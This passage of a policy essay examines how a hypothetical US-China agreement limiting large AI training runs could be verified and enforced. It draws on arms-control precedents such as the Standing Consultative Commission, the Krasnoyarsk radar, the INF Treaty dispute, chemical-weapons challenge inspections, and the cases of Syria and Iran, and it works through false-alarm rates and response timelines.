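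The UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s shows how hard it can be to inspect a country without exposing its other secrets. The security services that helped hide the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so information about the concealment could help someone planning to attack him. Iraq did have weapons work to hide, but its complaint that the inspectors were spying was also partly right. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A few weeks before those reports, American and British forces had bombed Iraq, and their targets included buildings belonging to the same security services.

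How hard it is to inspect something without exposing secrets depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who examines it closely may learn a company's legitimate secrets. Data centres fall between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but from outside nobody can tell a forbidden training run from a commercial service or an intelligence project.

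Baker is fairly optimistic about this. Nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear power plants are, and Washington and Moscow even told each other the locations of their nuclear missile bases. Baker argues that if inspectors had ways to check chips that preserved privacy, the remaining worries would be no worse than those that governments accepted for nuclear weapons.

That comparison is persuasive for locations but less so for records of use. Detailed records from an AI laboratory might well help a rival build a better model, whereas knowing where a missile base is doesn't help it build a better missile. The records could also become more revealing with age. Daley points out that a government has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data both now and with future AI systems.

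### Managed access and filterability

Managed access is the traditional way to protect secrets during inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, hosts may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, and give inspectors access to a random selection of rooms instead of all of them. If hosts withhold something, they must make every reasonable effort to show their compliance in another way.

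At a data centre, the rules for the example agreement might look like this:

- **Counting.** Inspectors see the chips and their serial numbers. The host covers screens, customer labels and cooling or network designs that it considers secret.
- **Sensors.** The secretariat brings two identical devices. The host picks one at random to take apart and look for hidden functions, and inspectors install the other.
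- **Reruns.** Inspectors repeat the chosen calculations in a sealed room with no outside connection. Only "match" or "no match" leaves the room, and both sides watch the staff erase the data.
- **Storage.** Detailed readings stay at the site under two locks, one for each country, and staff delete them after an agreed period unless a question is still open.

These rules partly achieve what Daley calls filterability. The system should separate the finding on compliance from all other information, because a promise that inspectors will ignore what they are not supposed to see is not enough. The inspected country should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* proposes a similar approach called "structured transparency", in which the parties let outsiders check a narrow set of agreed claims but withhold model weights, training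 data and unrelated details about their facilities.

The general idea also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

Even a simple answer can leak information if inspectors ask for it often enough. A year of daily "match" reports, each covering a different number of chips, could reveal when a laboratory starts its experiments and how often its equipment fails. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, the reports might reveal when the next model was due. Daley therefore wants engineers to test how much a system reveals when it is questioned repeatedly and its answers are combined with other sources. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown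 that a whole monitoring system can withstand a hostile government.

Better analysis improves spying as well as verification, so it does not necessarily make agreement easier. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a government worried about leaks restricts the data it provides, leaving the other side less sure about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the worry about leaks. Daley thinks filterability could slow this loop but would not end it.

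### How much doubt is acceptable?

No system will catch all cheating, so someone has to decide how much it may miss. Engineers can measure detection limits and false alarms. But according to Daley, Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, found that political actors decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and that they sometimes use real uncertainty for their own ends.

In the debate over banning nuclear tests, for example, a country could in theory muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but opponents of a ban assumed conditions that made it easy to achieve, and treated the possibility as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity, contain the explosion and hide all the other signs. Both sides had technical arguments, but the choice of standard could not be settled by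 science alone.

American officials defending the INF Treaty in 1988 used a more practical test, which was whether the United States would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Under that test, a small violation can go undetected for a while, as long as it stays small.

The example agreement could adopt the same test. Suppose daily totals for a whole site can reveal the diversion of 10,000 chips within a month, but not of 1,000. At a threshold of 10^26, those totals would be adequate for a single site. Based on the run-time table, 10,000 chips would need 289 days to finish a forbidden run, and 1,000 would need almost eight years. Inspectors would not need chip-by-chip records, which would reveal far more about the laboratory's work.

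At a threshold of 10^25, the same 10,000 chips could finish in 29 days, so the monthly warning would come too late. A lower threshold would cover more of today's models, but inspectors would have to find diversions a tenth of the size or find them ten times sooner. For either, they would probably have to ask companies for the more detailed records they least want to share.

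## What happens when one side suspects another of cheating?

Monitoring seldom proves that a country has cheated. More often it turns up something odd, such as an unfamiliar building or 3 million unexplained chip-hours, and a government has to decide whether to ask about it.

Under the US-Soviet nuclear agreements of the 1970s, an American question about Soviet compliance usually began with a satellite photograph or other intelligence. Officials in Washington assessed the evidence, and the president decided whether to raise the question. If he did, American representatives put it to their Soviet counterparts in private. The Soviets gave an explanation, and the two governments either settled the matter or reached deadlock.

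### A private forum in Geneva

These conversations took place in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which the two countries set up under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It was the first of several consultative commissions, which are standing forums where parties to an agreement raise compliance questions. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) describes sessions in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner, a deputy and advisers from each country. Either commissioner could call an extra session, and the two could exchange messages between sessions.

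Under the treaty, the SCC was to consider questions about compliance and also "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". A government could therefore ask about something puzzling without alleging a violation. The commission also wrote the procedures for dismantling surplus weapons and could discuss amendments. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *SCC* notes that it had no enforcement powers and could succeed only when leaders in both capitals wanted a solution.

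The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains declassified testimony from two American commissioners, Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, and a State Department report on the questions each country had raised. Intelligence agencies supplied the facts, a working group from several departments recommended what to do, and the president decided. Buchheim said there were no fixed criteria beyond common sense. Officials avoided trivial complaints and questions that would reveal how the United States had obtained its information.

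The SCC's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal thought this helped because the two sides could clear up an ambiguity before outsiders concluded that the treaty was falling apart. Buchheim said the word "cheating" came up in the meetings, but that Soviet officials reacted badly to hearing it in public.

Secrecy made it harder to reassure the American public. Six congressional committees received any understandings the SCC reached, but voters heard only general assurances. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that people were more inclined to believe a specific charge that nobody had specifically answered.

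### Silos, shelters and late paperwork

The State Department report describes eight American questions and six Soviet ones. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of an unfamiliar design. SALT I had banned new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, so the silos would have violated it if they were meant to hold missiles. The Soviet side said they were protected control centres for launching missiles from other silos. American intelligence gradually confirmed this, and the United States closed the question in early 1977.

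The main Soviet complaint was about shelters over American Minuteman missile silos. SALT I prohibited deliberate concealment that hindered the other side's satellites. From 1973, American crews modernising the silos put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over them, for between ten days and four weeks at a time. The United States said the shelters were only there to keep out the weather. In 1977 it cut their size by almost half, but the Soviets still objected. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, while maintaining that it had complied all along.

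The Soviet Union also backed down over its SA-5 air defence system. American observers suspected that it was testing an SA-5 radar against long-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty did not allow. Soviet officials denied it, but the activity stopped soon after the United States raised the matter. In both cases, keeping the matter private probably helped, because a government could change what it was doing without admitting to anything.

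The Soviet Union admitted to one breach. By early 1976 it had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers, and its delegation said so before the Americans could ask. It promised to finish by 1 June and to start no sea trials of replacement missile submarines until then. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union kept both promises, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the work was not finished until October. Graybeal called the missed deadline, which breached the SCC's dismantling procedures, the only clear Soviet violation he knew of. A CIA official testified that there was no evidence the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the treaty's limit on working launchers.

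The commission handled these questions well because neither government had to give up much to resolve them. The control centres did not violate the agreements, and neither the shelters nor the radar tests were worth losing the treaty over. Both governments also wanted the agreements to last.

### Krasnoyarsk: six years of argument

The ABM Treaty limited radars that could guide a nationwide missile defence. It required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, it stood ten storeys high and had been under construction for several years.

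The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reported that the American commissioner had told his Soviet counterpart that a Soviet radar in Siberia violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Soviet officials replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward across Soviet territory to cover missiles coming from the north-east.

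The SCC could not settle this dispute quietly. Katayev's colleagues had stopped the SA-5 tests without comment, but they could not do the same with a ten-storey radar. They had also given a false explanation for it, so backing down meant admitting to a lie as well as a violation. *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes an ambassador as saying that the dispute had become a matter of "face".

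US-Soviet relations were also much worse than in the 1970s. *Arms Control Discourse* (Everard) finds that the Reagan administration played down the Standing Consultative Commission during its first term, and that public charges of cheating left less room for useful talks there. *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon, 1988) lists unresolved disputes, such as the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, among the reasons Reagan stopped observing the SALT limits in 1986.

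Foreign ministers took over much of the bargaining. In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The United States wanted it dismantled unconditionally. The Soviet Union agreed to this in September 1989, and the next month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported.

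The United States had time to argue about the radar for six years because it never went into service. If one side suspected another of cheating with a large training run, it would have only weeks to settle the matter.

### A missile that looked legal

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile was harder to settle because the evidence was secret. The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles started at a range of 500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Obama administration began raising its concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia denied the charge and questioned American compliance.

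Either side could convene the INF Treaty's own forum, the Special Verification Commission, but the United States did not do so until autumn 2016. *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) reports that the commission met that November for the first time in 13 years. Within three months, press reports said that Russia was deploying the disputed missile.

Washington did not want to reveal how it had detected the suspected violation. Its 2017 compliance report listed the types of information it had given Russia but left out the details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). Washington published the missile's name only in late 2017. Russia then said that there was no proof and that the missile's range was much shorter than alleged. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned that new allegations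 could "derail" the commission's talks, RFE/RL (2017) reported.

In November 2018 the US intelligence chief, Dan Coats, explained the accusation more fully. He said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for some kinds of missile, and had then tested it from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Together, the tests helped Russia develop a banned missile, though neither would have looked illegal by itself.

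A Brookings article had suggested that the commission work out a way for Russia to show the missile to American experts. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister. American officials stayed away, saying that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its canister. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side had a right to look more closely. The United States left the treaty that August.

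An earlier meeting might have made it easier for Russia to stop before deploying anything. But the commission probably could not have saved the treaty if Russia wanted the missile more than the agreement.

### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a stronger remedy. Since 1997, any member has been able to demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to any site in another member country. The accused country has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, although governments have repeatedly accused each other of breaking the convention.

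Andersson Sundén and colleagues' explanation, that the suspect has a powerful protector, fits Syria, which Russia shielded in the UN Security Council. But Russia could not have stopped an inspection by itself under the OPCW's three-quarters rule. A protector probably matters more by making it easier for the suspect to turn inspectors away and by threatening the accuser with trouble elsewhere.

The accuser also takes a risk. Once inspectors arrive in the country, the host can take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, which may be long enough to clean a small laboratory. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can claim that they have cleared it. The accuser may have exposed a spy for no gain, and may face a demand to inspect one of its own sites in return.

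Governments also have gentler options. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples collected in England and did not demand a visit to Russia. In 2021, 45 countries questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, using a procedure that gives a member ten days to answer. Russia answered within days, largely with questions of its own.

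After almost thirty years without a challenge inspection, the first one would look like an extraordinary act of hostility. New START avoided this problem because neither country had to give a reason for its yearly visits, so a visit did not imply an accusation. The example agreement could likewise give each government a yearly allowance of visits that require no stated reason.

### Why most alarms can be false

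In 1975 American analysts examined signs that the Soviet Union might be blinding US satellites, perhaps with lasers. They concluded that the satellites had seen large fires along broken gas pipelines. Washington did not raise the matter with Moscow, but some American newspapers reported the incidents as a Soviet violation.

Even a good detection system produces many false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors review 1,000 cases, each covering a month of records from one data centre, and 2% of them are violations. If the system catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of innocent cases, it will flag 18 violations and 49 innocent cases.

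- Of the 20 violations, it catches 18.
- Of the 980 innocent cases, it wrongly flags 49.
- It sounds 67 times in all, and 18 ÷ 67, or about 27%, of the alarms are real.

A flagged company would probably be innocent, although an official who heard that the alarm was "90% accurate" might assume the company was almost certainly guilty.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common cheating is, which nobody knows. The table shows what that share would be if the alarm still caught 90% of violations.

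| Cases that are violations | Alarm sounds in 5% of innocent cases | Alarm sounds in 1% of innocent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 15% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |

Two officials could therefore look at the same alarm and reasonably disagree. One who thinks the other country rarely cheats would put the chance of a violation at 3%, while one who thinks it often cheats would put it at 82%. Better sensors would narrow this gap, and so would a long record of inquiries that ended in innocent explanations.

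A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose inspectors test the 67 flagged cases with another method that has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes. It would confirm about 16 of the 18 real violations and wrongly confirm two or three of the 49 innocent cases, so about 87% of the remaining alarms would be real. But requiring both checks to agree would miss about four of the 20 violations, and these figures don't hold if both checks rely on the same faulty list of chips.

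A 27% chance of a violation is far too low to justify punishment, but easily high enough to justify asking the suspected side for an explanation and perhaps carrying out an inspection.

### A suspected run under the example agreement

Suppose an employee of a Chinese company tells American intelligence about an undeclared training run on 100,000 chips. The company's records list those chips as serving customers. The tip arrives on the third day of the run, which would pass 10^26 operations after about 29 days at the speed assumed so far.

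Washington must first decide how much to reveal. If it gives Beijing the exact hour the run began, the company may be able to work out who talked. Graybeal told the senators he knew of no case in which protecting sources had stopped the United States from raising and defending a complaint. But the questions in the 1970s were mostly about large objects that both sides knew satellites could see. The 9M729 dispute is a better guide to what happens when the accuser cannot show its evidence.

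The United States could instead name the site and ask the joint secretariat to compare the site's electricity use with its records. If the two didn't match, the secretariat would have evidence of its own that both governments could see. But if American intelligence chose too many of the secretariat's targets, China would come to see the inspectors as spies, as Iraq did in the 1990s.

Beijing may also know nothing about the run. Soviet missile silos belonged to the Soviet government, whereas a private company could break the example agreement without telling anyone. Chinese officials might sincerely deny the charge and later find it embarrassing to correct themselves. Beijing should therefore say at first only that it is looking into the matter and has ordered the company to keep its records.

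The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues addresses this case by requiring a government that discovers a training run above the limit to report it and stop it. The example agreement could adopt a similar rule and treat prompt disclosure as evidence of good faith. The Soviet admission about late dismantling kept that problem small in much the same way. A government could still abuse the rule by secretly encouraging a company to exceed the limit and then blaming it when caught. The government's next actions would be more informative than its denial, because an innocent government would have little reason to keep inspectors away from the company's machines.

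An American company could put Washington in the same position, so both governments would need the legal power to question a company and freeze its records within hours.

### MIRI's 36 hours and five days

The SCC's timetable would be too slow here, as it usually met twice a year. Under the much faster MIRI draft, an accused government must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify within five days. Scher and colleagues set the five-day limit by halving the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days, because AI moves quickly. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the agreement's council for a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval.

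The table applies these deadlines to the suspected run, assuming the five days start with the query, the council takes two days to decide, and the inspectors need three days on site.

| Day of the run | Step | Share of 10^26 operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Washington sends its query | 10% |
| 4.5 | Beijing acknowledges it | 16% |
| 8 | Beijing's explanation is due | 28% |
| 10 | The council approves an inspection | 35% |
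| 11 | Inspectors enter | 38% |
| 14 | Inspectors report | 48% |

If everyone kept to the schedule, the two governments would have an answer just before the run was half complete. If the limit for the explanation were ten days, they would have the answer on day 19, when the run was about two-thirds complete.

The MIRI draft does not specify what happens if the explanation is late. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspection team, so the accused government could veto the inspection or object to individual inspectors. In the example agreement, a missed deadline should lead straight to a visit unless both governments vote to stop it.

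Five days may also be too short for a truthful answer. Officials would have to find the right people at the company, check what they said and get permission to repeat it to a rival. To meet the deadline, they might send a quick denial that they would later feel obliged to defend, as the Soviet Union defended its story about tracking objects in space. Letting them give a preliminary answer and correct it without penalty would reduce this risk.

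The same five days are too long for the largest sites. In this example, a million chips would finish the run in less than three days, before Washington had sent its query. With 10,000 chips, only 5% of the run would be complete by day 14, so the governments could take much longer. Scher and colleagues accept that even five days might need to be shortened.

Tying the deadline to the size of the site would make more sense. If a government had a tenth of the time that a forbidden run would take, it would have 29 days to explain an anomaly at a site with 10,000 chips, about three days at one with 100,000 and seven hours at one with a million. Seven hours is too short for a serious investigation, so at the largest sites the operator would have to pause the disputed work until the governments had an answer.

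Pausing 100,000 chips from day 3 to day 14 would waste 26 million chip-hours, worth about $53 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. If only 27% of alarms were real, most of the companies that paused would have done nothing wrong. The governments could require a pause only after a second check confirmed the alarm, and compensate companies that turned out to be innocent.

### Should a sensor be able to order an inspection?

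The automatic challenge inspections that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would spare governments from revealing secret sources as well as from accusing one another.

Automatic triggers for inspections have little precedent. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) credits the Open Skies Treaty with "automatic triggers". The treaty, in force since 2002, lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Each member has a quota of flights and can use it at 72 hours' notice without giving a reason. This shows that governments will accept inspections without an accusation. But governments still choose when and where to fly, so the flights are not triggered automatically by sensor readings.

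A trigger also needs a precise definition, which an evader could study. Graybeal warned the senators that defining a forbidden test exactly might encourage the Soviet Union to design around the definition. If 5 million unexplained chip-hours triggered a visit, a careful cheater would stay at 4.9 million. Inspectors could keep the exact figure secret or vary it at random, but a government whose company received a visit would then want proof that the inspectors had applied the rule fairly.

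False alarms could also use up the inspections a treaty allows. If inspectors reviewed 1,000 cases a year in one country, the first alarm would go off 67 times, but the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country. Inspecting after every alarm would reach that limit in less than four months, and most of the visits would be to innocent companies.

The first alarm should therefore lead to a request for an explanation, copied to both governments. A visit would follow only if a second, independent check also found a problem. At the error rates assumed here, that would happen about 19 times a year. Each government would keep its separate allowance of visits made without giving a reason, because the two automatic checks would still miss about a fifth of violations, and a tip from an employee might be the only sign of one.

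## What happens once a violation is established?

Detecting a violation does not ensure that the violator ends up worse off. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued this in a *Foreign Affairs* article called "After Detection—What?" in January 1961, when governments were preoccupied with how to detect secret nuclear tests. He wrote that detection would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

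The argument can be put as a simple sum:

*expected cost of cheating = chance of detection × chance of a response × cost of the response*

Suppose a violation is worth $10 billion to a government, and the penalty would cost it $50 billion. If inspectors catch 90% of violations but other governments punish only a tenth of those, the expected cost is $4.5 billion and cheating pays. Catching every violation would raise the expected cost only to $5 billion. If inspectors still caught 90% but governments punished half of those, the expected cost would be $22.5 billion.

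### What can the injured side do?

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) sorted the consequences for a violator into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and would be hard to keep up because the injured country would have other business with the violator. He also thought restoring the military balance was not enough, because a violator who was caught would be no worse off than without the treaty, and one who wasn't would be ahead. Iklé concluded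 that deterrence required a willingness to go beyond restoring the balance, which meant paying for more weapons and risking an arms race.

Governments have since tried most of the possible responses.

| Response | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War | The violator has to let inspectors in |
| Lost privileges | Syria's vote in the OPCW, 2021 | Costs the violator little |
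| Sanctions | UN measures against Iran, 2006 and 2025 | Vetoes and uneven enforcement |
| Matching the violation | The United States exceeding a SALT II limit, 1986 | More of the activity the agreement restricted |
| Force | Strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018, and on Iran in 2025 | Escalation, and possibly an end to inspections |

A further problem for treaties with many members is that most may not feel threatened by a particular breach. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Governments may also doubt the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, which became warier of later American claims. Roberts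 also suspects that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to help punish the violator.

### Syria: four years from attack to lost vote

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria acted quickly under the threat of American air strikes and pressure from Russia. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

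Chemical attacks in Syria continued, however, with chlorine attacks beginning in the spring of 2014. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Syria could keep chlorine because it has many legal uses, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon.

At first the OPCW could establish that an attack had happened but not who was responsible. The UN Security Council therefore set up a joint OPCW-UN team in 2015, one of several temporary bodies that Findlay lists as responses to a single crisis. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the one on Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for two others. Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria in February 2017, and that autumn Russia vetoed the renewal of the team.

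OPCW members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting, 82 to 24, to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. In April 2020 its new investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in Ltamenah in March 2017. Members gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. It did not, and in April 2021 they suspended its rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW.

The suspension came four years after the attacks on Ltamenah and did little to hurt the Syrian government. The investigators' findings were probably more useful than the penalty, because they gave prosecutors and other governments an official record of who was responsible.

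Military force had mixed results in Syria. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack, but within a year the Syrian government had used chlorine again, first in Saraqib and then in Douma, where the attack killed 43 people. American, British and French forces then struck three more sites in April 2018. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer, although by then the government was winning the civil war and had less use for them. Inspectors gained broad access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

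### Iran: two findings, twenty years apart

The IAEA's board first found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions (IAEA, *Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2005), based on breaches that inspectors had reported in 2003. The resolution set no date for reporting Iran to the Security Council (RFE/RL, 2005), and the board did not do so until February 2006.

The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium at the time and about 19,000 by 2013. Sanctions did not stop the programme, but they gave Iran a reason to bargain. In 2015 it accepted limits and closer monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The deal collapsed after the United States left.

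The second finding came on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA's board faulted Iran in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) for failing since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency had concluded that the sites belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, so the board was mainly condemning Iran's refusal to account for old work. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant.

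Israel began bombing Iran the day after the vote (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), and the United States later joined. Israel had prepared the attack well before then, and no international body had authorised it.

According to the UK government (2026), the board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council because members wanted to give Iran time to change course, and it deferred the report again in September 2025. In June 2026 the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) expressed regret that Iran had remedied nothing in 12 months. The board referred the case on 9 September, almost 15 months after its finding. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

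### Sanctions that a veto could not stop

The old UN sanctions had already returned through a separate procedure known as snapback, which was part of the Security Council resolution endorsing the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of a veto, because a permanent member could use it to block continued relief but not to stop the sanctions from returning.

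Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September only four countries voted to continue sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, and a later attempt also failed. The measures that returned at the end of September include an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium, asset freezes, and the right to seize banned cargo (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

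Russia and China maintain that none of this took effect. In June 2026 the American representative complained that they were blocking a report from the committee overseeing the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Even when a voting rule gets past a veto, it can't make the losing governments enforce the result.

### What inspectors can see in Iran now

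In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Iran cancelled the agreement two months later, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. That June, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim US-Iran deal, but Iran said the visits would happen only after a final deal (Associated Press, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

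By November the visits still had not taken place. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. The agency aims to check such material every month, but inspectors have not been able to check it since the bombing began.

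Inspectors have never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the UN nuclear agency about it just before the strikes, and inspectors had planned their first visit for the day the bombing started. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack again. Western governments reply that nothing technical prevents a visit.

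The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants known to be operating, which two decades of resolutions had not done. But they also left inspectors unable to say where the most highly enriched uranium was. If it is buried under rubble, the strikes may have set Iran's program back by years. If Iran moved it beforehand, a small secret plant might be enough to enrich it to weapons grade.

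### Do violators need help or punishment?

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They traced most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time it takes to change behaviour at home. Governments rarely impose serious penalties, which are costly and often look illegitimate. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended managing compliance through regular reporting, technical help, clearer rules and persistent persuasion.

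George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance proves little, because many treaties require roughly what governments would have done anyway, and governments avoid signing treaties they expect to want to break. A "deep" agreement, one that requires a large change in behaviour, usually creates a larger gain from cheating and so needs a credible punishment to match.

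Both sides of this argument expect high compliance, so counting how many governments comply cannot settle it. Evidence that breaches of demanding treaties usually end after advice, money or a clearer rule, without any threat, would support Chayes and Chayes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have the stronger case if breaches clustered where cheating was most valuable, and if the same government complied when it feared punishment and stopped complying when that fear faded.

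The arms control record contains both patterns. Many members of the Chemical Weapons Convention sent their first declarations late because they were unprepared. Russia needed years of extra time and foreign money to destroy its stockpile, and finished in 2017. Syria's government, however, understood the ban on sarin. It made its largest concessions when it feared an American attack, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would predict.

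Iran fits neither theory neatly. It knew the rules and had capable officials, so help with paperwork would not have solved the problem. But pressure without an offer often made it less cooperative, and its largest concessions came in 2015, when it faced sanctions and could gain relief from them.

In the example agreement, early breaches would probably include many honest mistakes, such as two offices counting the same chips or a company misjudging the size of a training run. Managing these mistakes would be easier and fairer than punishing them, but that would not hold for a government that deliberately hid a run. The agreement is fairly shallow because it does not require anyone to train less, though it becomes deeper if secrecy gives a laboratory a valuable lead.

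### Why a copied model is hard to undo

No inspection could prove that a company had deleted every copy of a trained AI model. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed and subtract it from the total, but a model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can send it elsewhere in about 27 minutes. A company could delete the model in front of inspectors and keep another copy.

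Chips still limit what the owner can do with the copies. Serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents takes a lot of hardware, but a single copy might need only a handful of servers. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to halt training before it produces a dangerous model. Otherwise, they argue, controls would also have to cover what finished models do, which is more invasive than checking whether someone is training a new one.

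The usual remedies don't work well for AI agreements. Letting the injured country train an equally powerful model would restore the balance but also create a second potentially dangerous model. Iklé's objection applies too, because the violator would lose only its head start.

The example agreement makes this somewhat easier because the violation is the failure to declare a run. The violator could hand over the training records and let the secretariat confirm the run's size. The other government would then have the information it should have had earlier, but it could not recover the time it lost.

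### Penalties that fit the breach

Responding quickly to a violation matters more for an AI agreement than it did for Iran. In the time between the IAEA board's 2025 finding and its report to the Security Council, a cluster of 100,000 chips could have completed 15 training runs of 10^26 operations each. The two governments would therefore need to agree on penalties before any violation occurred.

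*If Anyone Builds It*'s draft treaty gives its council four options after a violation: more monitoring or restrictions, making the violator give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, and recommending what the draft calls Protective Actions. It doesn't say which breach deserves which response. The example agreement could be more specific:

| Breach | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
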